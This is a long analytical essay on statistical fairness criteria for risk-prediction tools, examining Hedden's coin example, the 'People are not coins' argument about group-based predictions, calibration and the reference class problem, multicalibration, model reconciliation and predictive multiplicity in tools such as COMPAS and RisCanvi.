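Hedden's coins carry labels that state their true chance of landing heads. Defendants and borrowers have no such labels, so courts and banks estimate their risk from other people's outcomes. In *People are not coins*, Viganò and colleagues agree that Hedden's procedure is fair, and that one fair case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for all predictions. But because of this difference between coins and people, they don't think the example shows anything about the kind of prediction that data scientists usually make.

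They explain the logic with an analogy about whales. Suppose someone claims that a whale is healthy only if it is blue. There are two kinds of wh
ales, alpha-whales and beta-whales, and some healthy alpha-whales are red, so blueness is not necessary for health in whales generally. But a healthy red alpha-whale is no evidence about beta-whales, which may still need to be blue. If most whales are beta-whales, a whale doctor should keep checking their color. In the analogy, alpha-whales are individual-based predictions, beta-whales are group-based predictions, health is fairness, and blueness is a criterion such as equalized odds.

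### The five premises

The argument has five premises:

- **P1.** There are two ways to reach a probability for a person: from that person's data alone, or from data that include other people.
- **P2.** Hedden's coin example uses an individual-based estimate. It shows that the criteria it violates aren't necessary for fair individual-based predictions, and so aren't necessary for fair predictions in general.
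- **P3.** Many practices in data science, including COMPAS, use group-based estimates.
- **P4.** Using group-based estimates differs morally from using individual-based ones.
- **P5.** A criterion that isn't necessary for fair predictions in general may still be necessary for fair group-based predictions.

They conclude that Hedden has given people who use group-based estimates no reason to disregard the criteria.

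For P1, Viganò and colleagues contrast tossing one coin a thousand times with tossing a thousand coins once each. The second gives a single coin's chance only if the coins are identical. They take no position on whether the two kinds of probability differ in nature, or in how strongly they support a belief. They claim only that the difference is moral and applies to people. They think it isn't morally important which coins produced the data used to decide what to do with a coin.

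They support P2 by noting that Hedden treats the bias as a property of the coin and assigns the coins at random, so no one's score depends on facts about other people. For P3, they point out that COMPAS's developers needed the records of thousands of defendants and couldn't have trained a model on just one person's. P4 rests on the disputed principle that people should be treated as individuals. P5 states the lesson of the whale example.

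### How modest the conclusion is

The conclusion concerns only what Hedden has failed to show. In a 2023 summary of the paper, Corinna Hertweck, one of its four authors, writes that whether the criteria are necessary for most machine learning systems "remains undetermined," and that finding the right criterion for a given context is still an open problem. In the paper itself, she and her co-authors say they do not know which criterion would be right.

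Some of the paper's claims go further than its five premises support. According to the introduction, at least one of the criteria supplies a condition that group-based predictions may need, and according to a later passage, such predictions are fair "only if" different groups get proportionate attention. But all five premises could be true even if no statistical criterion were necessary for any kind of prediction.

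The whale argument is also very easy to imitate. A fair prediction made on a Monday can't refute the claim that equalized odds is necessary on Tuesdays, yet nobody takes that claim seriously, because the day of the week has no moral importance. P4 is supposed to show that the source of the data, unlike the day of the week, is morally important. But even a moral difference between two kinds of prediction wouldn't show that they need different criteria. Predictions about children differ morally from predictions about adults, but it doesn't follow that equalized odds is necessary for only one of them.

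### Where the labels came from

P2 is less secure than it looks. Hedden says that each coin is labeled with its bias, but not how anyone discovered the bias. Someone might have tossed that coin a thousand times, or the manufacturer might have tossed a thousand identical coins once each and printed the result on the next batch. The labels could be equally accurate either way, and it is hard to see why relying on tosses of other coins would make the procedure less fair. In Viganò and colleagues' own retelling, each coin can be thrown only once, which seems to rule out learning its bias from repeated tosses of that coin.

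They could answer that the history is irrelevant because the label states a fact about this particular coin. But then the example counts as individual-based because the number is right for the individual, whatever data produced it, while their definitions concern the data. A footnote counts data collection, training and testing as parts of determining a probability. So the argument combines the question of whose data the predictor used with the separate question of whether the resulting number fits the person. The coin example stipulates an answer only to the second.

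### Whether Hedden's extension already covers the case

The 2022 paper doesn't discuss Hedden's extension from coins to people, which bears directly on P5. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he allows the predictor to be any algorithm that uses any set of features. That includes one trained on thousands of other people's records, so the extension seems to cover group-based predictions. But he also stipulates that each person's probability equals their score. If that probability is the person's own chance, he has assumed that the group's rate is right for every member, and a defender of P5 can reply that members of real groups have different chances.

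Outside games of chance, however, Hedden means only the probability that a reasonable, informed person would assign. A group-based estimate can meet that weaker condition, so the numbers from his two rooms can describe such estimates too. Suppose past defendants with four kinds of record reoffended at rates of 0.75, 0.125, 0.6 and 0.4, and a tool uses these rates as risk scores. A clerk sends today's defendants to two waiting rooms at random, and the draw happens to reproduce Hedden's mix of scores. The expected error rates then differ between the waiting rooms just as they did with the coins. Few people would say that the tool has become unfair to the defendants in one of the rooms, or that the court should adjust it each day until the error rates match.

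Viganò and colleagues could object that the tool was never perfectly fair, because it judges defendants by other people's records. But they allow that such predictions can be fair overall, and if this one was fair overall before the clerk assigned the rooms, it is hard to see how the assignment could change that. So even group-based predictions probably don't need equal error rates across *every* pair of groups to be fair. It is more plausible that they need equal error rates across groups such as races and sexes. That narrower requirement depends on the kind of group, and it could apply equally to predictions from a person's own data.

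### From a pro tanto wrong to equalized odds

The paper also sketches a positive argument for further constraints:

1. Judging a person from other people's data is pro tanto wrong, because it fails to treat the person as an individual.
2. Good enough results can outweigh this wrong. For example, a group-based prediction might raise the chance of preventing a more serious wrong from 60% to 80%.
3. The gain may not be sufficient by itself, because a total benefit can hide large inequalities between groups. The harm of misclassification may also have to be proportionate across them.
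4. A statistical criterion, perhaps equalized odds, could be what makes the harm proportionate.

Equalized odds would then be necessary for fair group-based predictions, but this reason for requiring it would not apply to individual-based predictions, because they don't involve the original wrong.

This view depends most on the requirement of proportionate harm, which is also its least supported part. Viganò and colleagues introduce the requirement for the sake of argument, as a view that isn't implausible, and don't define "proportionate." They take the idea from an article on racial profiling by Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser. They also adapt a proposal by the philosopher Clinton Castro, who thinks a decision-maker fails to respect someone's individuality by exposing them to a risk of misclassification they could reasonably reject. In Viganò and colleagues' version, a fairness criterion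 would specify which risks no group could reasonably reject. This partly explains what "proportionate" means, but it doesn't resolve disputes like the one over COMPAS, where people disagree about whether Black defendants could reasonably reject a higher false positive rate from scores that were about equally reliable for both races.

The proposed remedy also does not match the wrong. If it is wrong to judge a man by what other people did, it is wrong even when the prediction about him comes true, and regardless of what happens to people of other races. Equalized odds only compares error rates between groups. A footnote in the paper connects the two by suggesting that, since group-based predictions always infringe the right to be treated as an individual, group fairness can guarantee that the resulting harms and benefits fall proportionately on the groups affected.

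That is reasonable to want, but a tool's owner can achieve it by harming more people. In the earlier example with two groups of 1,000, the owner could equalize the false positive rates by flagging 210 non-reoffenders in group B instead of 90. This would wrongly flag 120 more people without treating them any more as individuals, and it would not help anyone in group A.

### The charge of redundancy

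Viganò and colleagues respond to the objection that if group-based predictions are already wrong, it may seem pointless to look for further conditions that they violate. They reply that the objection rests on what the philosopher Shelly Kagan called the additive fallacy, the assumption that if a factor is morally relevant, changing it alone must always, or nearly always, change the verdict. Kagan rejected this assumption because moral factors don't have to add up, since one factor may matter only when another is present.

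If a group-based prediction brings only trivial benefits, nothing outweighs the pro tanto wrong, so the prediction is unfair whether or not its error rates are equal. But equal error rates might determine whether a prediction is fair overall when it prevents a serious harm. They compare this with judging people by skin color, which they suppose is always pro tanto wrong. Even so, it might be permissible, or even obligatory, to use ethnic identity in a search for a terrorist if this were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb.

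The reply works against the charge that a second condition is logically redundant, but not against someone who denies that benefits can outweigh the wrong at all. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that tools such as COMPAS infringe the right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate doesn't address this. In her view, punishing people based on predictions is incompatible with negative retributivism, which holds that the state may punish people only if, and only as much as, they deserve it. If she is right, equal error rates can't make predictive punishment acceptable. But her argument is about criminal justice, so it wouldn't prevent an insurer or a hospital from appealing to benefits.

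### Coins from one mint

A variation on Hedden's example applies the fairness criteria to group-based estimates. A mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coins that look identical. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 30%. The coins are unlabeled, but the mint has tossed thousands of others once each, and 60% landed heads. A predictor therefore gives every new coin a score of 0.6 and predicts heads.

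Two hundred people each receive a coin. The 100 people with 0.9 coins go to room A, and the 100 with 0.3 coins go to room B. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, the results are as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Land heads, predicted heads | 90 | 30 |
| Land tails, predicted heads | 10 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, whether heads or tails | 0.6 | 0.6 |
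| Share of people scored 0.6 who land heads | 90% | 30% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 10% | 70% |

Equalized odds holds because, in both rooms, the predictor predicts heads for everyone whose coin lands tails. Statistical parity and the two balance conditions also hold. But calibration and predictive parity fail by a wide margin.

In Hedden's rooms, calibration was the only criterion that couldn't fail, because each score was the individual coin's own chance of landing heads. Here calibration can fail too, because each score is the rate for a mixed batch. So changing the reference class changes which criteria can fail, which supports the suspicion that Hedden's example is a poor guide to group-based predictions. But this doesn't support equalized odds, because the problem shows up as a failure of calibration, the only criterion Hedden was willing to keep.

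Now suppose the mint stamps a star on 80% of the 0.9 coins and 20% of the 0.3 coins. Among starred coins, the rate of heads is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Among unstarred coins, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A predictor who uses a separate rate for each class will predict heads only for starred coins. The next table compares this method with using the overall rate and with knowing each coin's own bias.

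| Source of the score | Scores | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | Wrong predictions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coins from the mint | 0.6 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 80 |
| Coins with the same marking | 0.78 or 0.42 | 80% and 20% | 20% and 80% | 64 |
| The coin's own bias | 0.9 or 0.3 | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 40 |

As the predictor's information improves, the number of mistakes falls by half, but the gap in error rates grows from zero to the largest possible. Calibration holds only once the predictor knows each coin's own bias.

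Someone who judged group-based predictions by equalized odds alone would have to prefer the overall rate to the rates by marking, even though the overall rate ignores useful information and produces more mistakes. Viganò and colleagues would also ask whether the prediction does enough good to outweigh the wrong, and a score that is the same for everyone may do very little good. Still, equalized odds is a strange safeguard against being grouped with other people, since a predictor can satisfy it by putting everyone in one group.

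The mint example tests only the statistical half of their argument, not P4, because coins have no claim to be treated as individuals.

Whether calibration exposes the error also depends on how people ended up in the rooms. If the mint's coins had gone to the two rooms at random, each room would have had about 50 of each kind, and the score of 0.6 would have looked well calibrated in both while being wrong for every coin. Calibration exposed the error only because the rooms separated the two kinds. Hu points out that any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated for some group, since one can always group together the people it is wrong about. But before the outcomes are known, it is hard to tell which groups to compare.

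### Why equalized odds?

The mint example also shows that "proportionate misclassification harm" can mean several things. Suppose that everyone predicted to get heads spends a night in jail. Ten of the 100 people in room A and 70 of the 100 in room B then go to jail by mistake. The harm is seven times as great in room B when measured against everyone in the room, but it is the same in both rooms when measured against the people whose coins land tails, as equalized odds requires, because all of those people go to jail. Viganò and colleagues give equalized odds as an example but do not argue for measuring the harm that way.

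Hinsch starts from a similar complaint but defends a different criterion. In his example, women leave leadership positions earlier than men on average, so employers hesitate to hire an ambitious woman who has no intention of leaving. She can object that they are judging her by her group. Hinsch thinks the problem is less the statistical reasoning itself than the amount of information behind it. His test of procedural fairness is equal predictive values across demographic groups. He also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate, but as a separate demand of distributive justice. So one can worry about group-based predictions and insist on proportionate burdens without accepting equalized odds.

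Two of the four, Loi and Heitz, presented another paper at the same conference, *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022). They argue that violating calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others, so arguments from particular examples don't generalize. This fits their resistance to generalizing from Hedden's coins. It also means that a persuasive case for equalized odds in sentencing, for example, wouldn't show that it's required for every prediction that uses other people's data.

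### Fair equality of chances

A later proposal, *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023), ties the choice of fairness criterion to what justifies giving people unequal outcomes. It begins with an example adapted from Robert Long, in which a grader marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, and each paper objectively deserves an A or a B.

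| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve A, get A | 2 | 200 |
| Deserve B, get A | 1 | 100 |
| Deserve A, get B | 100 | 1 |
| Deserve B, get B | 200 | 2 |

In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct. Yet only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who deserve an A receive one, compared with 200 of the 201 deserving Muslim students. If the grade is the benefit and the quality of the paper justifies it, the Buddhist students have a strong complaint.

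The general principle is that equally deserving people should have equal prospects regardless of their socially salient group. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it affects how people interact in many areas of life, as with race and sex. "Deserving" is a placeholder for whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need, effort or merit. Let J measure this, let U measure the benefit or harm that a person receives from the procedure, and let G be the person's group. For every value j and any two groups g and g′, the average benefit must satisfy:

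E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′)

Loi and colleagues show that equalized odds is a special case of this principle. Suppose a city gives cash to families to keep children in school, and the money should go to exactly those families whose children would otherwise leave early. U is whether a child's family gets the money, and J is whether the child would leave without it. The principle then requires children who would leave to have the same chance of their family receiving the money in each racial group, and likewise for children who would stay.

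A different example leads to equal predictive values. A company lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars but advises against it when their risk of a fatal crash is too high. The authors assume that everyone the company clears to race has an equal claim to survive, and that people who ignore a warning do not have the same claim. Here the benefit U is survival, and the justifier J is the company's recommendation. Cleared drivers must therefore be equally likely to survive in every group. The authors admit that this moral theory is unusual and that they chose it partly to make the example work.

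None of the three variables records whose data the predictor used. The principle would require equalized odds whether the city used each child's own attendance or former pupils' records to predict who will leave school. On this view, equal error rates can be necessary even for individual-based predictions, whereas P2 took Hedden's coin example to show that they aren't. Loi and colleagues say that Hedden showed only that a fair algorithm can violate equalized odds between groups that aren't socially salient. Their argument has the same form as the one about whales, but it divides the cases by the type of comparison group. Unlike the division by data source, this also accounts for the waiting-room example.

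The support for this view is largely intuitive. If courts convict 30% of innocent Black defendants and 20% of innocent white ones, Loi and colleagues think this is pro tanto unfair even if the cause merely correlates with race. In a case from Fabian Beigang, an algorithm is biased against young people, and one ethnic group has a higher false positive rate only because more of its members are young. Beigang uses the case as an example of unequal error rates that are not unfair, but Loi and colleagues think the algorithm is unfair to the ethnic group as well as to young people. Hedden could accept that the inequality is regrettable and still blame the background conditions or the decision, as he does elsewhere.

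The principle may also select neither criterion, and its authors think this could be the usual result. If a defendant's future conduct justifies detention, the principle supports equalized odds. But if detention is justified by the danger the defendant poses at the time of the hearing, then J is a level of risk, which can't be determined just from knowing who later reoffends. Insurance raises the same difficulty, because a driver's premium is supposed to reflect her risk whether or not she later crashes. To check that equally risky men and women pay the same, someone must first work out who is equally risky, and the answer will depend on the reference class.

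## The problem of choosing one reference class, and the proposal to use many

Calibration fared better than any other criterion in Hedden's coin example. Its defenders often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. If a tool is calibrated by race, a judge can supposedly read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of reoffending, whether the defendant is Black or white. Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture and finds it throughout the literature, among both critics and supporters of calibration.

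The picture is accurate for Hedden's labeled coins, because each label is the coin's own chance of landing heads. Hu argues that it is wrong for people. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a tool calibrated across some of them can be badly miscalibrated across others.

### What Emily's score means

In Hu's example, a tool gives people in eight equal-sized groups a score of 8, which is meant to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how many of them actually have the outcome.

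| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The tool is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, since every figure in the last column is 80%. It isn't calibrated by sex, because an 8 corresponds to 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women.

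Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if the reference class is white people or 20-year-olds, 70% if it is white women of 20, 67.5% if it is women, and 65% if it is white women of all ages. Calibration by race determines what her score means only if race is the right reference class for her.

Within the table, 70% is probably the best estimate because it uses all three facts about Emily. But real people have far more than three recorded features, and the narrowest class soon has too little data, as it did for Alfred, the only Canadian former Scout in the crowd. Hu also points out that the Same Meaning picture assumes a lot. If race were the right reference class for everyone, no further fact about Emily, such as her sex or a disability, could be a reason to change the estimate.

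A weaker claim about calibration is still true. Someone who knows only a person's score will learn nothing more about the risk by finding out the person's race. But race can become informative once they know something else, such as the person's sex. Among women who score 8, the rate is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. Among men who score 8, it is 90% for Black men and 95% for white men. So a judge who knows the defendant's sex has a statistical reason to consider race, even though the tool is calibrated by race. Some computer scientists wanted calibration partly to remove this incentive.

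Hu argues that we can know that calibration within certain groups fixes the meaning of every score only if we know that those groups include the right reference class for every person scored. But anyone with a general method for finding the right class could look up the rate in that class and would not need calibration. The Same Meaning argument therefore helps only people who know that the groups include the right classes but have no general method for finding them.

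The dilemma counts against the claim that calibration determines what a score means, but it is a much weaker objection to using calibration to check for mistakes. A developer who doesn't know which class is right for Emily can still discover that a score of 8 corresponds to 67.5% for women, and do something about it. Hu accepts that people who use calibration as a diagnostic have no reason to stop.

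### Retreating to groups

A defender of calibration could stop talking about individuals and claim only that women's scores, taken together, mean the same as men's. Hu thinks this gives up most of what made calibration attractive, because a judge has to interpret one defendant's score, and no defendant is the average woman. The tool scores people who are women and many other things, so it doesn't produce special "woman scores." Emily would find little comfort in learning that, on average, white and Black people who score 8 have the outcome equally often.

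Hedden's own concern, unfairness to individuals in virtue of their group, lies between the two, and he suspects that miscalibration by race involves it. Hu replies that a statistical pattern can't establish this. Suppose a bank relies on scores alone, and a Black woman of 35 gets a score that is too high. The tool may be miscalibrated for women, for Black women and for 35-year-olds, and the figures don't show which of these memberships, if any, explains her score. Group membership sometimes does explain a score, for example because the tool uses race as an input, or because it learned patterns that fit the majority from records containing few people from a minority. But an investigator has to examine the tool and its data to find this out, and either problem can occur whether or not the tool is calibrated.

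This casts doubt on whether calibration is necessary for fairness in Hedden's sense. If scores can be miscalibrated by group without anyone being treated differently because of their group, a tool could fail calibration and still be fair in his sense. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee, which gave men and women with the same application the same verdict, is arguably an example.

### Equal rates and equal chances

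Error rates raise a similar problem. The philosopher Sune Holm tried to justify several fairness criteria with John Broome's principle that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When there are too few kidneys for equally needy patients, a lottery at least gives them equal chances. Holm suggested that equal false positive rates likewise give defendants who won't reoffend an equal chance of release, whatever their race.

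Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that a false positive rate is a ratio within a group and needn't be any individual's chance. Many tools are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. If such a tool flags 30% of the non-reoffenders in each racial group, none of them had a 30% chance of being flagged, because each person's record determined whether the tool would flag them.

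Tools with a random element don't avoid the problem. Suppose that, among defendants who won't reoffend, a system releases Black men and white women with a probability of 60%, and Black women and white men with a probability of 40%. If the four groups are the same size, the release rate is 50% for men, women, Black defendants and white defendants. A Black woman still has a lower chance of release than a white woman or a Black man. Viganò and colleagues suggest that fairness might require equalized odds for group-based predictions, but equalizing odds between races and between sexes doesn't guarantee individuals equal chances.

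Hu makes the same objection to Eva's base rate tracking, which requires differences in average scores between groups to match differences in their base rates. Eva argues for it by saying that it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much safer than Black applicants if white applicants don't default much less often. If this is a claim about how to treat each applicant, it assumes that the default rate for an applicant's race is the right estimate of that applicant's risk.

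Hu thinks philosophers missed the problem partly because of the examples they use. The people in these examples often have only one feature, such as the room they are in, so there is only one possible reference class. These philosophers also mean different things by "fair." Hedden is concerned with individuals, Eva with groups and Robert Long with procedures, yet they treat one another's examples as evidence about a single question. Hu doesn't reject simplified examples, and her own argument depends on one. But Hedden's example leaves out the choice of reference class, which a court has to make when it estimates a defendant's risk.

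### Calibration within many groups

If no single reference class is clearly right, a developer can try to calibrate the estimates within many classes at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed this method, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They worried that if a community's members were, on average, unlikely to repay loans, a lender could save effort by giving every member the community's average as a score. The scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who were likely to repay would be refused loans along with everyone else.

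To use multicalibration, a developer first chooses a collection of groups and a tolerance, α. The groups can overlap and needn't involve race or sex. The collection might contain every sufficiently large group defined by four recorded features, such as women under 25 with a steady job and no prior arrests. A model, meaning the fitted rule that turns features into estimates, is α-calibrated on a group if, for every score v, the average true probability among group members who receive v is within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for a share α of the group, because some scores go to too few people to check. The model is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection.

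The algorithm that achieves this is simple:

1. Start with any estimates, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. In each group, take the people with roughly the same score and compare their average score with the rate at which similar people in the records had the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's scores by the difference, keeping every score between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such differences remain.

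Correcting the estimates for one group can introduce errors in the estimates for another, so the algorithm may return to the same group several times. It eventually stops because every correction makes the estimates more accurate overall.

In Hu's example, everyone starts with an estimate of 0.80. If the collection contains men and women, the algorithm moves the men to 0.925 and the women to 0.675. It then checks the racial and age groups again. The largest remaining gap is 0.025. Black women, for example, have a rate of 0.70 but an estimate of 0.675. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm stops.

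Emily's estimate is now 0.675, which is closer than before to the 70% rate for white women of 20. The correction improved the estimates on average, but it raised the estimate for Black men of 35 from 0.80, which was exactly their rate, to 0.925. Adding all eight combinations of race, age and sex to the collection would fix this error and bring Emily's estimate to about 0.70. Her estimate therefore still depends on which groups someone decided to include.

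A developer can include a great many groups. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that part of the requirement. Greater precision adds much more, since halving the tolerance multiplies Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of records by about 45. Computing time is another limit, because in general the algorithm has to search through all the groups for one that needs correcting. The researchers prove that avoiding this search is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider intractable in the general case.

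The proposal is also an alternative to equalized odds. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts rain a year ahead for ten days in two cities, giving each day a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts could hardly have been better. The mayor of A could still complain that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about her city's sunny days than about B's, even though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

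Viganò and colleagues could set this example aside as they did the coins, since days have no claim to be treated as individuals. An example about people is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic testing company would not help its Ashkenazi customers by lowering their risk estimates to equalize error rates. Multicalibration instead requires the company to look for differences in risk within both populations, so that it doesn't judge anyone by ancestry alone. Unlike equalized odds, this addresses at least part of the complaint about being judged by one's group.

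Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't claim that multicalibration is enough for fairness. It can't correct biased records, and it achieves little if the records contain few members of a group or few facts about them. The researchers also accept that a society might deliberately choose equalized odds to make up for past discrimination.

Hu grants that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate. But a group for which an imperfect model remains miscalibrated may be the right reference class for the person being judged. In her view, adding groups brings a developer closer to solving the reference class problem but never guarantees that two people's scores mean the same thing.

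### One prediction and many predictions

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, agree that statistics can't solve the problem for one person. They call this the individual reference class problem and distinguish it from the problem at scale, which arises when a model makes predictions about thousands of people. A hospital, for example, might estimate every patient's chance of being readmitted within twelve weeks and send nurses to visit those at highest risk. If two equally good models give very different lists of patients to visit, the hospital's choice between them seems arbitrary.

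The problem at scale arises when two models are both consistent, within some tolerance, with every reference class that anyone has checked, but often make substantially different predictions. With a tolerance of 0.05, the models must differ by more than five percentage points for at least 5% of people.

Calibration doesn't rule this out. The mint in the earlier example makes 0.9 coins and 0.3 coins, and stamps a star on 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Suppose it also nicks coins in the same proportions, independently of the star. One model uses only the star, and gives 0.78 to coins that have one and 0.42 to coins that don't. Another uses only the nick in the same way. Both are calibrated and equally accurate, but for a coin with a star and no nick, the star model gives 0.78 and the nick model gives 0.42.

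Roth and Tolbert argue that a model that makes thousands of predictions is less arbitrary than a single prediction, even though each of the model's predictions depends on a debatable reference class. When two models disagree about many people, those people form a large reference class, and the actual rate in that class will show that at least one of the models is wrong.

### Reconciling two models

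*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure called Reconcile. It measures accuracy by squared error, the average of (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If everyone has a true probability of the outcome, a model that gives those probabilities has the lowest possible expected squared error, so a model with a higher expected error than another can't be giving the true probabilities.

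Suppose two models score 10,000 people and agree closely on all but 1,000 of them. For those 1,000, the first model predicts 0.70 and the second 0.40. In the records, 450 of them had the outcome, a rate of 0.45. The first model's prediction is 0.25 too high, so the procedure subtracts that amount from its estimates for those people and leaves its other estimates unchanged.

Before the correction, the first model's squared errors for the 1,000 people add up to 450 × 0.3² + 550 × 0.7² = 310. Afterward, they add up to 450 × 0.55² + 550 × 0.45² = 247.5. The correction therefore lowers the mean squared error across all 10,000 people by 62.5 / 10,000 = 0.00625. In general, the reduction equals the share of people affected times the square of the shift, here 0.1 × 0.25². This holds even if the model's estimates vary within the group, as long as they average 0.70. The two models now predict 0.45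 and 0.40, only five percentage points apart.

The first model usually gives higher estimates than the second for some people and lower estimates for others. The procedure therefore divides the people the models disagree about into those two groups, so that the differences can't cancel out. It then makes whichever correction reduces squared error the most and repeats the process with the updated models.

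The process must end, because squared error can't fall below zero and every correction lowers it by at least a fixed amount. Let ε be the difference between estimates that counts as a disagreement, and let α be the share of people about whom some disagreement is acceptable. While the models disagree about at least a share α, one of the two groups must contain at least α/2 of the population. The models' average estimates for that group differ by more than ε, so the actual rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model reduces squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. The procedure rounds its corrections, which can cost up to half of this gain. If the models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, the number of corrections is therefore at most

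16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²)

For two models with squared errors of 0.1, and with α and ε both at 0.05, the limit is 25,600 corrections. Roth and Tolbert give a rougher estimate for the same settings, leaving out constant factors, of 800 corrections and about 34,000 records. The records must be ones that neither developer used to build a model. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth and colleagues say it would be the same if each person's file listed the position of every molecule in their body.

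They also extend the procedure so that anyone can challenge a model by naming a group for which they think it is wrong. If the group and the error are both large enough, the model's owner corrects the model. Otherwise, the challenge fails. With suitable precautions, the owner can use one set of records to judge a very large number of challenges. The developer is then no longer the only one who chooses the reference classes. For example, a defendants' organization that suspects a tool overstates the risk for older people with a single old conviction could challenge it on that group.

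### What agreement leaves open

Two models can agree and both be wrong. Reconciling the star model with the nick model moves both predictions to 0.60 for coins with exactly one of the two marks, because those coins land heads 60% of the time. The models now agree about every coin. But coins with both marks land heads about 86% of the time, and both models still predict 0.78 for them. The procedure never checks these coins because the models agreed about them from the start. Each individual coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.3, and neither model ever predicts either value.

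Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement but not truth. No record of past weather could distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where half the days were chosen at random in advance and rain was certain on those days. The procedure only requires people to accept the same data and to give up a model when someone produces a more accurate one.

Agreement about most people also doesn't help the rest. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell him his true probability. They can only guarantee that few people are in his position, which makes it practical for an institution to treat such cases differently. It could send them to a panel of experts, or use whichever estimate is better for the person.

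This is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't answer Emily. The individual reference class problem also arises for people the models agree about, because a third model might use a feature that both ignored. Hu's objection to multicalibration also applies here. She cites the reconciliation work as a contribution to accuracy, and says that the moral appeal of calibration came from its promise about what a particular person's score means.

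Still, Roth and Tolbert are right that it matters what is being evaluated. A defendant's release next Tuesday happens only once, but a court's policy of releasing everyone who scores below 0.3 applies to thousands of people. The court can find out how many of them reoffend, whether the rate is higher among men, and whether another model would have done better. This makes it possible to test a complaint that the policy is badly founded, but not a defendant's complaint that the estimate is wrong for him in particular.

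Even the first kind of complaint is harder to test in practice than the theorem suggests. The procedure assumes that the records are a fair sample of the people whose risk the model will estimate. A court never learns whether the people it detained would have reoffended, so it can't check its estimates for them directly. Many courts also handle too few cases to collect 34,000 new records before laws, policing or the population change.

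### Equally accurate models in practice

Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. When the models make different predictions about the same person, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Roth and colleagues think this multiplicity persists because developers usually search for the best model of a fixed type, such as a short scoring sheet or a decision tree. A reconciled model might not belong to that type, so a court that wants a scoring sheet defendants can understand may have to accept some disagreement that reconciliation could have removed.

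This disagreement is most likely to affect people near the threshold. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) consider every possible way of assigning yes-or-no predictions to a set of people, and keep those whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the model's owner will tolerate a one-point loss of accuracy, or ten extra expected mistakes. Reversing the prediction for someone with a 55% chance of the outcome adds only 0.1 expected mistakes, so the owner could reverse 100 such predictions. For people with a 90% chance, each reversal adds 0.8, so the owner could reverse only 12. Dai and colleagues derive a formula for how likely a person's prediction is to change from one acceptable model to another, based on how uncertain the prediction is and on features of the whole dataset.

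*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that estimates vary most near decision thresholds and that this disproportionately affects people from minority groups. A tool could therefore have equal error rates across races while its predictions about one race depended much more on the developer's arbitrary choices than its predictions about another. None of the criteria in the COMPAS dispute measures this difference.

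Multiplicity can also make a tool fairer. Dai and colleagues show that, among models with nearly equal accuracy, the fairest by statistical parity or error rates can be much fairer than one picked at random. This matters because, under American discrimination law, a lender may have to abandon a model that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would serve its business equally well. The impossibility theorems still apply, so searching among these models can't satisfy every fairness criterion, but it can remove disparities that aren't needed for accuracy.

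Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined how often good models disagree about real people. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, with records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. In 39% of the cases, the person returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. Singh and Castillo searched for simple point-scoring models that were about equally accurate, had similar gaps in error rates between groups, and never raised a prisoner's score for making progress in rehabilitation. The models weighted the features differently, but their predictions for individual prisoners agreed much more often than they would in the mathematical worst case.

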